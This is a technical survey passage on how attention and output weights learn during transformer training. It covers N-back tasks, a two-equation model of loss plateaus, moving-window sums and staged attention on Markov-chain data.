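Gong predicted failure only for N greater than 1, but the ALiBi models also failed at N = 1. The current letter probably contributes to this failure, because it is at distance 0 and so always has a smaller penalty than the letter before it. The argument also covers only a single head. Several heads with different slopes could favour a middle distance to some extent by subtracting one output from another, though they could not single it out cleanly.

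*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), a theoretical paper on predicting the next token from the last few, constructs a related transformer. The transformer's first layer has several heads with no content term, each copying the token from one fixed distance. A single head in the second layer then uses these copies to compare the current context with earlier ones. The paper sets all the weights by hand, which proves that such a solution exists but not that training finds it. The evidence that models trained on N-back copy and then compare is indirect. They perform almost perfectly with position codes that let a head single out distance N, and poorly with the other codes.

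### How the two terms develop during training

Gong measured the small N-back models only at the end of training. Gong and Zhang followed attention epoch by epoch, but they did not separate match trials from non-match trials. As a result, nobody has shown when a one-layer model's attention begins to depend on content, or whether this happens before, while or after the diagonal appears.

The two-letter proof gives some reason to doubt that a purely positional diagonal comes first. Even if fixed attention picks out the target well, it hardly reduces the loss below what a model achieves by always predicting the overall frequency of matches. Training by gradient descent changes parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss at that moment, so it should do little to strengthen the position term until the content term has at least a small effect. The same difficulty arises with two layers, where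 copying a letter forward doesn't lower the loss until a later step makes some use of the copy.

Work on simpler models does not settle the order in which position and content are learned. *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024) analyses one attention layer that learns to imitate a second layer, where both position and content determine how tokens are combined. The learner's best solution relies on either position or content, depending on the amount of data and the balance between the two in the layer it imitates. This result identifies the best solution but does not show the sequence of events within a training run. One-layer N-back also differs from this model because it needs both terms in the same head. A direct test would save checkpoints throughout training, split the attention scores at each one into position and content terms, and plot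 the position margin alongside the difference in target weight between match and non-match trials.

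## One relevant position: equations for how attention and output weights learn together

Zucchet and colleagues studied a task that, unlike N-back, requires retrieval but no comparison. Their model is simple enough that two equations describe its training. These equations explain why attention hardly changes at first and then concentrates quickly. Attention receives no training signal until the output weights have learned something.

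### The task and the simplified model

Each input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors, $x_1$ to $x_T$. Every vector has $d$ entries, which are independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. The correct answer depends only on the last vector:

$$y^* = W^* x_T,$$

where $W^*$ is a fixed matrix that the model doesn't know. It has to learn both which vector matters and what to do with it.

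The model's answer is

$$y = W \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t x_t,$$

where the softmax turns the attention scores $s_t$ into the weights $\alpha_t$. There are no queries or keys. Training adjusts the scores directly, one per position, along with the output matrix $W$, to reduce the squared error. The trained model therefore attends to the same position in every sequence. At the start all the scores are equal, so each position has a weight of $1/T$, or about 0.2 per cent when $T = 512$.

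The irrelevant vectors have the same distribution as the relevant one, so no choice of $W$ can filter them out, and the model has to use attention to do it.

### Why a score moves slowly while its weight is small

Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to the slope of the loss. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, worked out this slope for attention scores step by step. Let $b_t$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the weight on position $t$. Raising one score raises its own weight and lowers all the others:

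$$\frac{\partial \alpha_r}{\partial s_t} = \alpha_r(\delta_{rt} - \alpha_t),$$

where $\delta_{rt}$ is 1 if $r = t$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $b_r$ and adding up over all positions gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_t} = \alpha_t\Bigl(b_t - \sum_r \alpha_r b_r\Bigr).$$

The bracket compares position $t$ with the average over all positions, weighted by current attention. If extra weight on $t$ would reduce the loss more than average, the bracket is negative and the score of $t$ rises. The bracket is multiplied by $\alpha_t$, the attention weight that the position already has, so the score of a position with 1/512 of the attention changes at 1/512 of the rate that the bracket alone would give.

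As the target gains weight, it also comes to dominate the average inside the bracket. When the other positions are all alike, the two effects combine into a factor of $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the target weight. This factor is about 128 times larger at $\alpha = 1/2$ than at $\alpha = 1/512$, and it shrinks again as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Concentration would therefore start slowly and speed up even if the benefit of attending to the target stayed constant. In this task, the benefit also changes, starting from zero.

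### The two equations

The irrelevant positions all have equal scores throughout training, so attention depends only on the margin $D$ by which the target's score exceeds theirs. The softmax margin rule therefore holds with equality, $\alpha = 1/(1 + (T-1)e^{-D})$.

One number also describes the output matrix. If $W$ starts at zero, it stays a multiple of $W^*$, and Zucchet and colleagues write it as $W = (w/\sqrt{d})\,W^*$. They assume that each column of $W^*$ has length 1, so the output weights are exactly right at $w = \sqrt{d}$. With very small training steps and unlimited data, the two numbers follow

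$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1}{d}\left[\alpha S - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{T-1}\,w\right],$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{d}\left[w S + \frac{1-\alpha}{T-1}\,w^2\right].$$

Here $S$ stands for $\sqrt{d} - \alpha w$, and time $t$ is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate.

The target's contribution to the output has size $\alpha w$ and should have size $\sqrt{d}$, so $S$ is the shortfall. In the equation for $w$, the shortfall increases the output weights in proportion to $\alpha$, because $\alpha$ is the share of the target vector that reaches them. The subtracted term comes from the irrelevant vectors, which pass through the same output weights and add noise that smaller weights would reduce.

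The equation for $D$ begins with the softmax factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. Inside the bracket, the shortfall appears again, multiplied by $w$ because attending more to the target helps only to the extent that the output weights already map the target to the right answer. The last term is an additional benefit, since moving attention to the target takes it away from the irrelevant vectors and so reduces the noise.

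At the start $w = 0$, so the right-hand side of the second equation is zero. The output weights do receive a signal, but it is weak, at $1/(T\sqrt{d})$. Once they have grown a little, the margin begins to grow too. This raises $\alpha$, which strengthens the signal for the output weights, so the output weights and the margin speed up each other's growth.

### How long the slow start lasts

Near the start, $\alpha$ is about $(1 + D)/T$, and the noise terms are negligible if $T$ and $d$ are large. Writing $c = 1/(T\sqrt{d})$ reduces the equations to

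$$\frac{dw}{dt} = c\,(1 + D), \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = c\,w,$$

with the solution

$$w = \sinh(ct), \qquad D = \cosh(ct) - 1.$$

For small $t$ these are roughly $ct$ and $(ct)^2/2$, so the output weights grow in proportion to time, while the margin grows with the square of time and is much smaller. The natural unit of time is $1/c = T\sqrt{d}$. For vectors with 64 entries, this is 4,096 for a sequence of 512 vectors and 512 for a sequence of 64.

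The linear solution becomes inaccurate once $D$ is no longer small, because the softmax depends on $e^D$, which grows much faster than $1 + D$. The last two columns of the table below use the full exponential.

| Time as a multiple of T√d | Time for T = 512, d = 64 | w, linear | Margin D, linear | Margin D, exponential kept | Target weight relative to its start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 410 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1.01 |
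| 0.5 | 2,048 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 1.15 |
| 1.0 | 4,096 | 1.18 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1.2 | 4,915 | 1.51 | 0.81 | 2.06 | 7.8 |

A plot of the loss would show almost none of this. At time 4,096 the output weights are about 16 per cent of the way to $\sqrt{d} = 8$ and the target weight has more than doubled, yet the loss has fallen by only about 0.1 per cent because the target's contribution depends on the product $\alpha w$, and $\alpha$ is still below half a per cent.

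Zucchet and colleagues used the linear solution to estimate when the loss has fallen by a given share $\varepsilon$:

$$t_\varepsilon = \frac{T\sqrt{d}}{2}\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\bigl(\varepsilon\, T\sqrt{d}\bigr).$$

They then simulated the model for many values of $T$ and $d$ and measured the plateau as the time until the loss fell to 0.2 of its initial value. A power law fitted the results almost perfectly, with the plateau lasting $1.51\,T^{0.99} d^{0.49}$. The exponents are very close to the predicted 1 and 1/2, but the predicted length is much too high. For $T = 512$ and $d = 64$, the theoretical formula gives about 18,000, while the fitted law gives about 5,600.

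A correction that is not in their paper removes most of this gap. While $\alpha$ is small it is close to $e^D/T$, so the equations become $dw/dt = c\,e^D$ and $dD/dt = c\,w\,e^D$. Dividing one by the other gives $dD/dw = w$, and hence $D = w^2/2$. The time until $w$ runs away is then

$$\frac{1}{c}\int_0^\infty e^{-u^2/2}\,du \approx 1.25\,T\sqrt{d}.$$

$w$ can't actually grow without bound, because $\alpha$ can't exceed 1, but the plateau is over by the time this limit matters. For $T = 512$ and $d = 64$ the formula gives about 5,100, within 10% of the fitted value. The formula also has no logarithm, which fits the measured exponents better. A small margin builds up slowly during most of the plateau, and the acceleration at the end takes very little time.

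### If one half were already correct

The same equations show what would happen if the model had to learn only the attention or only the output weights. Zucchet and colleagues did not report this calculation.

If attention is perfect ($\alpha = 1$), the equation for $w$ becomes $dw/dt = (\sqrt{d} - w)/d$, so the output weights approach their target exponentially over a time of order $d$ (here 64), regardless of sequence length. If the output weights are perfect ($w = \sqrt{d}$), the margin grows at a rate close to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^2$, and attention that starts at $\alpha = 1/T$ takes a time of order $T$ (here 512) to concentrate on the relevant position.

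More exactly, the loss takes a time of about 50 and 530 to fall to 0.2 of its initial value when the two halves are learned separately, and about 5,600 when they are learned together, almost ten times the sum. Neither half is especially slow to learn by itself, so the long plateau comes mainly from their dependence on each other.

If the output weights $w$ stay at their starting value of 0, attention never changes. If attention stays uniform, as it is at the start, the output weights eventually reach $\sqrt{d}$, but the loss falls only by a fraction $1/T$ because the right answer is still obscured by the other vectors.

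Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, proved a similar result for a different task, deciding whether a word of any length contains a particular symbol. Their model has one attention score and one output weight for each symbol in the alphabet. They showed that training either set alone leaves a substantial error for at least one choice of symbol. Training also fails if it starts from uniform attention, takes one step on the attention scores and then fully trains the output weights. It succeeds with one step on the output weights, then one large step on the attention scores, then further training of the output weights.

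They also tried these schedules on single-location regression, a task close to that of Zucchet and colleagues. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) introduced this task with a relevant position that changes from one sequence to the next. The results are averaged over 50 runs, for sequences of ten vectors with 50 entries each.

| Training schedule | Test loss |
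|---|---|
| Attention and output together | 0.01 |
| Attention only | 0.50 |
| Output only | 0.48 |
| One attention step, then output | 0.43 |
| One output step, then one attention step | 0.28 |
| One output step, one attention step, then output | 0.01 |

The order matters less in larger models. Han and Ghoshdastidar trained a four-head model on a task with two target symbols and found that training attention alone reached 94 per cent accuracy, against 99 per cent for joint training. They suggest that some heads' random output weights already favoured a target symbol, which gave attention a usable signal from the start. In a real transformer the output weights rarely start at exactly zero, so "output first" means that they make substantial progress before attention does, though attention may move slightly in the meantime.

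### What repetition in the data changes

Real text is full of repetition, and Zucchet and colleagues added two kinds of it to their task. They illustrate both with Harry Potter's name, which recurs many times within a chapter and is much more common across the books than Sirius Black's.

In a variant that imitates repetition within a chapter, the relevant vector appears at $B$ fixed positions in each sequence instead of one. Uniform attention then gives it a total weight of $B/T$ from the start, which strengthens the early signal for both the output weights and the scores. The plateau shortens by a factor of $B$, to about $T\sqrt{d}/B$, and the simulations gave an exponent of −0.99 for $B$. But the model learns to divide its attention among all $B$ positions, so it can't handle sequences in which the relevant vector appears only once.

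For repetition across the data set, they replaced the relevant vector with one particular vector, always the same, in a share $p$ of the sequences. The model sees this vector so often that the output weights soon learn what to do with it. That is enough to make attending to the last position worthwhile, so attention begins to concentrate, and the greater target weight then helps the model learn the correct output for all other vectors. The plateau lasts roughly

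$$\frac{T\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}.$$

With $d = 64$, repeating the vector in 20 per cent of sequences shortens the plateau by a factor of 1.8, and repeating it in 40 per cent shortens it by a factor of 3.3. When every sequence repeats the vector ($p = 1$), the dimension disappears from the formula and the plateau lasts about $T$. This matches the calculation above for a model whose output weights are already correct, because learning what to do with a single vector is so easy that only attention limits the speed of learning.

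The benefit persists on test sequences without the special vector, but it is temporary. Once attention has settled, the model learns the other directions in the data only from the remaining share $1-p$ of the sequences, so with $p = 0.4$ it learns them at about 60 per cent of the normal speed. Repetition does not change the solution the simplified model eventually reaches, but more realistic models can overfit to the repeated material, as the same researchers found in an associative recall task.

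Less varied data can therefore make attention concentrate sooner without improving the final model, so how early a head's attention sharpens is a poor predictor of how well the model will generalise.

### The same task in a transformer

Zucchet and colleagues also trained a standard transformer with two layers and four heads per layer, though without layer normalisation. They moved the relevant vector to a random position in each sequence and marked it with an extra input, set to 1 for that vector. The model therefore had to compute its attention scores from the input. It still went through a plateau and a sudden drop in loss, and the number of training steps on the plateau followed

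$$0.76\, d^{1.29}\, T^{0.80}\, B^{-0.80}.$$

Doubling the sequence length lengthens this plateau by a factor of 1.7, compared with 2 in the simplified model. Doubling the dimension lengthens it by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.4. The equations correctly predict that longer sequences and higher dimensions slow learning, but not by how much. More repetition across the data set shortened the plateau, especially at high dimensions, but no power law fitted this effect well.

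When the relevant position was the same in every sequence, the plateau's length grew as $T^{0.29}$, compared with $T^{0.58}$ when the position was random and the model had to use the marker. For $T = 256$ and $d = 64$, the fitted laws give plateaus of about 3,400 and 8,300 steps, respectively. Removing the marker made almost no difference when the position was fixed, so the model probably relied on the position code alone. In this task, finding a vector by its position was easier than finding it by its content. Extra layers and heads slightly lengthened the plateau, but the learning rate was not tuned for each model size.

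The choice of training algorithm mattered much more. The equations describe plain gradient descent, while the transformer was trained with Adam, which adjusts each parameter's step to the recent size of its gradients. In a one-layer, one-head version, the plateau grew as $d^{1.44}T^{1.07}$ under stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and as $d^{1.31}T^{0.57}$ under Adam. On the hardest versions of the task, Adam was almost a hundred times faster than SGD.

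Sequence length may matter so much less with Adam because of how Adam scales its steps. A target weight of $1/T$ makes the softmax gradients small, so SGD takes small steps. Adam largely cancels a factor that shrinks all of a parameter's gradients alike. But this can't be the only reason for Adam's advantage in general. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) reports that SGD's final loss was about 8 per cent higher than Adam's in a GPT-style language model, and about 10 per cent higher after gated convolutions replaced the softmax attention.

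### Why attention keeps sharpening, and where it stops

After the sudden drop in loss, the output weights in the simplified model stay close to the best value for the current attention. Most of the remaining learning raises the margin, but more and more slowly, because the softmax factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ shrinks towards zero. With a single fixed target, the equations imply that the margin eventually grows with the logarithm of time.

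When the right position depends on the input, the late phase follows a different law. In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) trained small models to imitate a fixed model whose softmax was very sharp. Long after the value matrices had settled, the spread of the scores, $\beta$, kept growing roughly with the cube root of training time, so doubling it took about eight times as much training. They trace this to inputs on which the two highest scores are nearly tied. The share of inputs that remain ambiguous falls as $1/\beta$, and so does the loss. The slope of the loss is therefore proportional to $1/\beta^2$, and $\beta$ grows at a rate proportional to that slope, which gives the cube root. They also found exponents close to 1/3 in some attention heads of the Pythia language models.

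Agarwal and colleagues describe a different sequence, in which attention often settles early while the values continue to improve. The disagreement may depend partly on what is plotted. An attention weight that has reached 0.99 can hardly rise further, so an attention map can look settled while the underlying scores are still growing.

In other tasks, attention may not come close to concentrating on a single position. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (*Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, 2026) trained one-layer models to predict the next token from sequences that mixed informative tokens with common, uninformative ones. Models with nearly the same loss differed widely in how much attention they gave the informative tokens. Raising the learning rate of the query and key matrices made attention sharper.

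To find out why, they held the total attention on informative tokens at fixed values and trained only the output weights. When the output weights were the product of two matrices, the loss came close to zero with just 20 per cent of the attention on informative tokens, and raising that share beyond 40 per cent soon brought little further gain. A single output matrix learned more slowly, so sharper attention continued to reduce the loss for longer. The common tokens are recognisable, unlike the random vectors of Zucchet and colleagues, so the output weights can learn to ignore them. A trained model with diffuse attention may therefore still have found the relevant information.

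Sharp attention can also arise when a task doesn't require it. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, analysed a model that can fit its answer equally well with uniform attention or with all its weight on one position. They proved that training values and scores together drives the weight towards a single position, the one whose value was most useful at the start. This happens because of the same feedback as in the two equations above, where a position with slightly more weight gets a larger update to its value, which then increases its weight.

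This limits what we can conclude from a sharp attention map. The diagonal in the N-back maps moves to the correct distance when N changes, so it can't be an arbitrary winner of this kind. But its narrowness may reflect this tendency of training as well as what the task requires.

### What the simplified model leaves out

The equations assume infinitely small steps, exact averages over the data, long sequences and output weights that start at zero. These assumptions make the predictions only slightly less accurate. When Zucchet and colleagues trained the simplified model with random starting weights, batches of 32 sequences and $T = d = 256$, the loss, target weight and output weights all followed the predicted curves closely.

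The more serious omission is that attention cannot respond to what a sequence contains, because each score is a free parameter. In the task of Marion and colleagues, the relevant vector can be at any position, and only its average direction distinguishes it from the others. A model must learn that direction to find the vector and a second direction to read the answer from it. They proved that gradient descent can learn both, but for a model that replaces the softmax with a function applied to each score separately. Positions in that model don't compete for attention as they do in the equations above, where the competition produces the factor of $1/T$.

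The equations fit N-back less closely. In the regression task, the output weights can learn something useful while attention is still uniform, and this starts the feedback between the output weights and attention. In one-layer N-back, the output weights can learn almost nothing until attention responds to the letters, and the simplified model has no equation for that response. The simplified model describes more directly how the first layer of a two-layer model could learn to copy a letter forward, provided the second layer already makes some use of the copy.

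## Moving-window sums: attention changes before the loss falls

According to the two equations, attention and output weights both improve for a long time before the loss falls noticeably. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, looked for such progress in a small transformer that learns to add neighbouring numbers. They found that attention shifts towards the right inputs well before the loss drops. When they altered attention during training, the plateau became longer or shorter.

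### The task

The model reads 16 random numbers from 1 to 16, followed by a separator, and then has to produce 16 outputs. The first output is a copy of the first input. Every later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs modulo 17 (the remainder after division by 17). The table shows a shorter example with the inputs 5, 14, 9 and 3.

| Output | Input 1 (5) | Input 2 (14) | Input 3 (9) | Input 4 (3) | Calculation |
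|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | needed | | | | copy of 5 |
| 2 | needed | needed | | | 5 + 14 = 19, remainder 2 |
| 6 | | needed | needed | | 14 + 9 = 23, remainder 6 |
| 12 | | | needed | needed | 9 + 3 = 12 |

A language model predicts each token from the position just before it. With 16 inputs, the two numbers to add are therefore always 16 and 17 steps back, and a head can attend to them by distance alone. Attention that ignores content is enough here, unlike in one-layer N-back, because this model has a feed-forward network, which can convert the head's sum of the two input vectors into the correct remainder.

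### A head without the softmax

The model has one layer and one head, with a residual stream and layer normalisation. Gopalani and Hu trained it with Adam on 256 new sequences at every step, so it could not lower its loss by memorising examples.

They also replaced the softmax with linear attention, which uses the raw attention score directly as the weight:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} s_{ij}\, v_j .$$

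These weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. For example, a head might give four positions the weights 2, 2, 0.5 and −0.5, and raising one weight does not lower the others.

An earlier explanation of sudden learning motivated this choice. Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, trained transformers on tasks with an intermediate step and saw the loss stall for hundreds of epochs before the models abruptly learned that step. They traced the stall to the softmax and shortened it by modifying the softmax. Linear attention lacks the softmax factor that slows the growth of small weights, so if a plateau still appears, the softmax can't be its only cause.

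The plateau appeared even without the softmax. When Gopalani and Hu put the softmax back, the plateau lasted longer, and the model showed the same repetitive outputs and similar internal vectors during it. The softmax therefore seems to prolong the plateau but isn't necessary for it. They also saw abrupt learning in models with more layers or heads, and in models trained with SGD.

However, the change in attention may look more gradual with linear attention than it would with softmax attention. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a task in which each position must output the previous token, varying the amount of training data rather than following a single run. Softmax attention jumped to the correct pattern at a training set size of about 300, whereas linear attention first spread evenly over all tokens and then sharpened gradually as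 the data increased. If attention changes similarly during a run, a softmax model might give less advance warning of the fall in loss than the linear one.

### Attention progress during the plateau

Gopalani and Hu measured how much of the head's attention falls on the needed positions. Since the weights can be negative, they used absolute values:

$$\text{attention progress} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} |A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)} |A_{ij}|}.$$

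Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $\Omega$ is the set of pairs in the correct pattern. In the example above, if the two positions with weight 2 are the needed ones, the measure is 4/5, or 0.8.

A head with equal weights everywhere would score about 0.08 over the 16 rows that produce outputs, because 31 of the 392 weights in those rows are on needed positions.

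During training, the measure rose steadily from near 0 to about 0.8. Between steps 50 and 150, it rose clearly while the loss barely moved. The loss then dropped sharply, and accuracy rose just as sharply at the same time.

The arithmetic of the task may help explain the delay. A model that uses only one of the two inputs can rule out just one of the 17 possible answers, because the other input can be any number from 1 to 16. Its loss on that output would fall by only 2 per cent, from about 2.83 to 2.77, whereas using both inputs could reduce it to 0. A head can therefore make considerable progress towards the right attention pattern before the model's predictions improve much.

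This would also explain why some related tasks have much shorter plateaus. When Gopalani and Hu trained models to copy or reverse a sequence, the plateau was very brief. Each output in those tasks depends on only one input, so finding that input gives the whole answer.

The measure has a weakness. By the same arithmetic, a head that put all its weight on just one of the two needed inputs would score a perfect 1, even though the model could do little better than guess.

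Other parts of a model can also improve before the loss falls. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained transformers on ten algorithmic tasks and found ranges of training compute over which the loss hardly improved. In the models' internal representations, they found useful features already forming over those ranges. Disrupting a single learned feature could severely damage performance, so at least some of the features mattered to the final solution.

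### Repeated outputs and parallel vectors

During the plateau, the model quickly learns to copy the first input but gets most of the other outputs wrong. If it guessed the remaining 15 outputs at random, its overall accuracy would be about 12 per cent. Other tasks have similar partial solutions. A model learning to add numbers of up to four digits gets the final carry right first, and a model learning to rearrange a sequence first produces the right tokens in the wrong order.

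The model also tends to repeat the same token. Gopalani and Hu call this repetition bias and measure it as the share of neighbouring outputs that are equal. This share rose to about 0.8 within the first 50 steps. In correct answers it would be only about 0.06, since two neighbouring sums are equal only if the inputs two places apart happen to match. The model therefore can't simply be copying a common pattern in its training data.

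At the same time, the vectors inside the model became nearly parallel. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Averaged over all pairs of output positions except the first, it rose to about 0.95. Gopalani and Hu call this representation collapse. To find where it began, they compared the residual stream immediately before and after attention. Only the vectors after attention became parallel, and they also grew longer. A head that adds much the same mixture of inputs at every position would have this effect.

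The cause of the repetitive outputs is still unclear. One possible reason is that repetitive sequences are easy to learn. When Gopalani and Hu trained a model to repeat the first input 16 times, they found no plateau in the loss. A simpler factor may be that until the model can identify the inputs it needs, its best prediction at every position is that all 17 numbers are about equally likely. Gopalani and Hu always took the token with the highest probability, so even a slight preference for one number would make the model repeat it.

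The repetition takes another form when neighbouring outputs can never be equal. In the prefix-sum task, each output is the running total of the inputs modulo 17, and no input is 0, so the total always changes. Early in training, the model still used only a few different tokens, though it no longer repeated the same token side by side, and the average cosine similarity reached about 0.8.

Large language models go through a similar collapse early in training. Gopalani and Hu gave 100 science questions to early checkpoints of four Pythia models and compared the last-layer vectors for the eight tokens each model generated. The average similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers were one repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, the similarity fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. These measurements don't show whether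 slow attention learning causes the collapse in language models.

### Changing attention during training

Attention rose before the loss fell, but anything that improved steadily during the plateau would have done the same. To test whether attention affects when the loss drops, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention weights on the needed positions by a constant during training. They did not do this for the first output because the model learns it early.

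Multiplying by 10 from the start made the model learn faster. The average similarity of its internal vectors peaked at about 0.6 instead of 0.95, and only briefly. For a head with equal weights, this change would raise the attention progress measure from 0.08 to about 0.47. When the multiplication began at step 25, 50 or 75 instead, the similarity dropped at once, then repetition declined and the model solved the task.

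Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 instead kept the model on the plateau much longer. Throughout that time, its outputs were repetitive and its vectors were nearly parallel.

This is stronger evidence than the curves, because the length of the plateau changed in the expected direction whether Gopalani and Hu strengthened or weakened attention to the needed positions. Baherwani and colleagues later sped up learning in softmax models with a similar bias. But multiplying the attention weights also multiplies the gradients that pass through them, so the needed positions have ten times as much influence on how the query and key matrices change. Learning may be faster partly because attention is better at that moment and partly because attention learns more quickly afterwards.

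Another set of experiments avoids this problem. Gopalani and Hu trained a model to the end, copied some of its parts into a new model, froze them, and trained the rest from random starting values. To supply the correct attention map, they had to copy the query and key matrices, the embeddings (the vectors for tokens and positions) and the normalisation before attention.

| Parts frozen at their final values | Plateau | Highest average similarity |
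|---|---|---|
| None | long | about 0.95 |
| Embeddings, query and key matrices | no significant plateau | about 0.45 |
| Embeddings and all four attention matrices | no significant plateau, learning slightly faster | about 0.15 |
| Feed-forward network | still substantial | collapse still occurs |
| Embeddings and the final output layer | still substantial | collapse still occurs |

With the correct attention map in place, the rest of the network learned quickly. The frozen embeddings alone can't explain the fast learning, because freezing them together with the output layer didn't remove the plateau. The head's value and output matrices also affect collapse, since freezing them as well reduced the similarity from 0.45 to 0.15. From these results, Gopalani and Hu concluded that learning the attention map is a major bottleneck.

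### Does attention or the output come first?

This conclusion seems at odds with the account of Zucchet and colleagues, in which attention gets a useful signal only after the output weights begin to learn. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025), a mathematical analysis of one-layer transformers trained to sort inputs into two classes, finds the same order. Early in training, the value matrix and the feed-forward network change substantially, while the query and key matrices hardly do.

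The two accounts are compatible because one part of the model can start learning first and another can finish last. Han and Ghoshdastidar observed both in a single run of their symbol-detection task, with an alphabet of 50. The output weights began to single out the right symbol while attention was still nearly uniform. Attention began to change noticeably at about step 31 and was almost fully concentrated by step 127. In many of their tasks, accuracy rose only once attention was close to its final state.

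In another of their tasks, the model had to decide whether the total number of "ab" and "ba" pairs in a string was even, which is true exactly when the first and last letters are the same. Here the output weights led only at the very beginning of training, and attention settled before they did.

Gopalani and Hu tracked attention but had no comparable measure for the output side, so their curves don't show which changed first. Their frozen-attention result fits the earlier calculation, which assumed one of the two was already correct and predicted that correct attention would nearly eliminate the plateau. But the calculation also predicted a substantial benefit from correct output weights, and freezing the feed-forward network helped little.

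This comparison puts the feed-forward network at somewhat of a disadvantage. An attention map has the same meaning in any network, because the third output depends on the second and third inputs however the model represents numbers. But a trained feed-forward network works only with the vectors that its original embeddings and value matrix produced. The new model starts with different vectors and has to learn to match them.

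A better test of the output side would freeze everything except the query and key matrices. If the plateau remained, attention would be slow to learn even with a good signal from the rest of the network. If the plateau became much shorter, the main cause would be that attention and the output have to learn together.

In a student poster, *Shortening the Loss Plateau*, Yue, Li and Cho suggest that the real bottleneck may instead be learning suitable internal representations. They trained the same kind of model on prefix sums first and found that it then learned moving-window sums with no plateau. Training on moving-window sums mostly changed the constant terms in the attention layer. But their experiment can't separate learning representations from learning attention. In Gopalani and Hu's prefix-sum model, the head attends to the matching input and the previous output, so training on prefix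 sums teaches part of the attention pattern as well as addition modulo 17.

Yue and colleagues also mixed moving-window sums with products and differences in training. This reduced the number of samples needed to learn sums from 16,256 to 10,542, and products from 93,568 to 13,288. The gain could come from attention, since all three tasks use the same pairs of inputs, or from more varied internal representations, as they propose in their poster.

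### The right pattern has to be known in advance

Computing attention progress, like computing the target weight, requires knowing the correct positions. The task's rule determines these for moving-window sums but not for prefix sums, where a model could add up all the inputs so far or add the newest input to the previous output. Gopalani and Hu's model mostly did the latter, so a measure based on the first solution would have given it a low score even when its answers were correct.

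The choice is even harder with more than one layer. Gopalani and Hu trained a two-layer model to count how often each number occurs in a sequence, and measured attention progress only in the first layer, where the trained models consistently had a recognisable pattern. The measure can reveal hidden progress in a run once the final solution is known, but it can't predict when the loss will drop on a task whose solution nobody has worked out.

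## Markov chains: several relevant positions learned in stages

When a task depends on several earlier positions, a model has to find all of them and divide them among its heads. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained a small transformer on such a task. All its heads first concentrated on the most influential positions, and then one head at a time moved to the others.

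### Three groups of positions

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which a fixed number of preceding tokens determine the probabilities for the next one. Here that number is 12, and there are 50 possible tokens. The 12 positions form three groups: 1 to 4 steps back from the token to be predicted, 5 to 8 steps back, and 9 to 12 steps back. Each group has its own matrix $A_k$, which turns the average of the group's four tokens into a score for every possible next token:

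$$x_t \sim \text{softmax}\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{3} A_k \sum_{i \in I(k)} \tfrac{1}{4}\, x_{t-i}\Bigr).$$

$I(k)$ is the set of distances in group $k$, and each token $x$ is a vector with a single 1 and 49 zeros.

The three matrices are random and differ systematically only in scale, which is 28.9 for the nearest group, 17 for the middle one and 10 for the farthest. If the four tokens in a group are all different, the nearest group typically raises or lowers a candidate token's score by about 2.0, the middle group by 1.2 and the farthest by 0.7. A rise of 2.0 multiplies a token's odds by about 7, and a rise of 0.7 by about 2.

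Three heads in a single layer are enough to compute the scores in the formula. Each head splits its attention equally among the four positions in one group, and its value matrix applies that group's $A_k$. The outputs of the three heads are then added to give the scores. A single head couldn't do this, because it would apply the same value matrix to all 12 positions.

The heads can also use fixed attention, which doesn't depend on which tokens are at the attended positions. This works here because the correct scores are a sum to which each earlier token contributes separately, and heads with fixed attention can compute such a sum. Fixed attention fails in one-layer N-back because the answer depends on two letters jointly.

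### From uniform attention to one group per head

Yüksel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with three heads, a feed-forward network, a residual stream and layer normalisation on 9,000 sequences of 20 tokens. They plotted the attention maps at four points in training. The table shows how many heads concentrated on each group.

| Training step | 1–4 steps back | 5–8 steps back | 9–12 steps back |
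|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (uniform attention) | none | none |
| 60 | 3 heads | none, but some residual attention | none |
| 300 | 2 heads | 1 head | none |
| 1,000 | 1 head | 1 head | 1 head |

In these maps, the position one step before the predicted token stands out less than the other relevant positions. The model makes its prediction from that position, so the residual stream there already contains that position's token. The model can use this token without attending to it, so a low attention weight there doesn't mean that the token has little influence.

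The final division of labour isn't the only one that fits the data. Suppose only two positions matter and the correct scores are $A_1 x_{t-1} + A_2 x_{t-2}$. One head could give the first position 2/3 of its attention and the second 1/3, while another head did the reverse. With the value matrices $2A_1 - A_2$ and $2A_2 - A_1$, the two heads together would produce the same scores. Yet training consistently led to separate groups. The tendency of softmax training towards low entropy, which Varre and colleagues proved for a simpler model, may be part of the reason.

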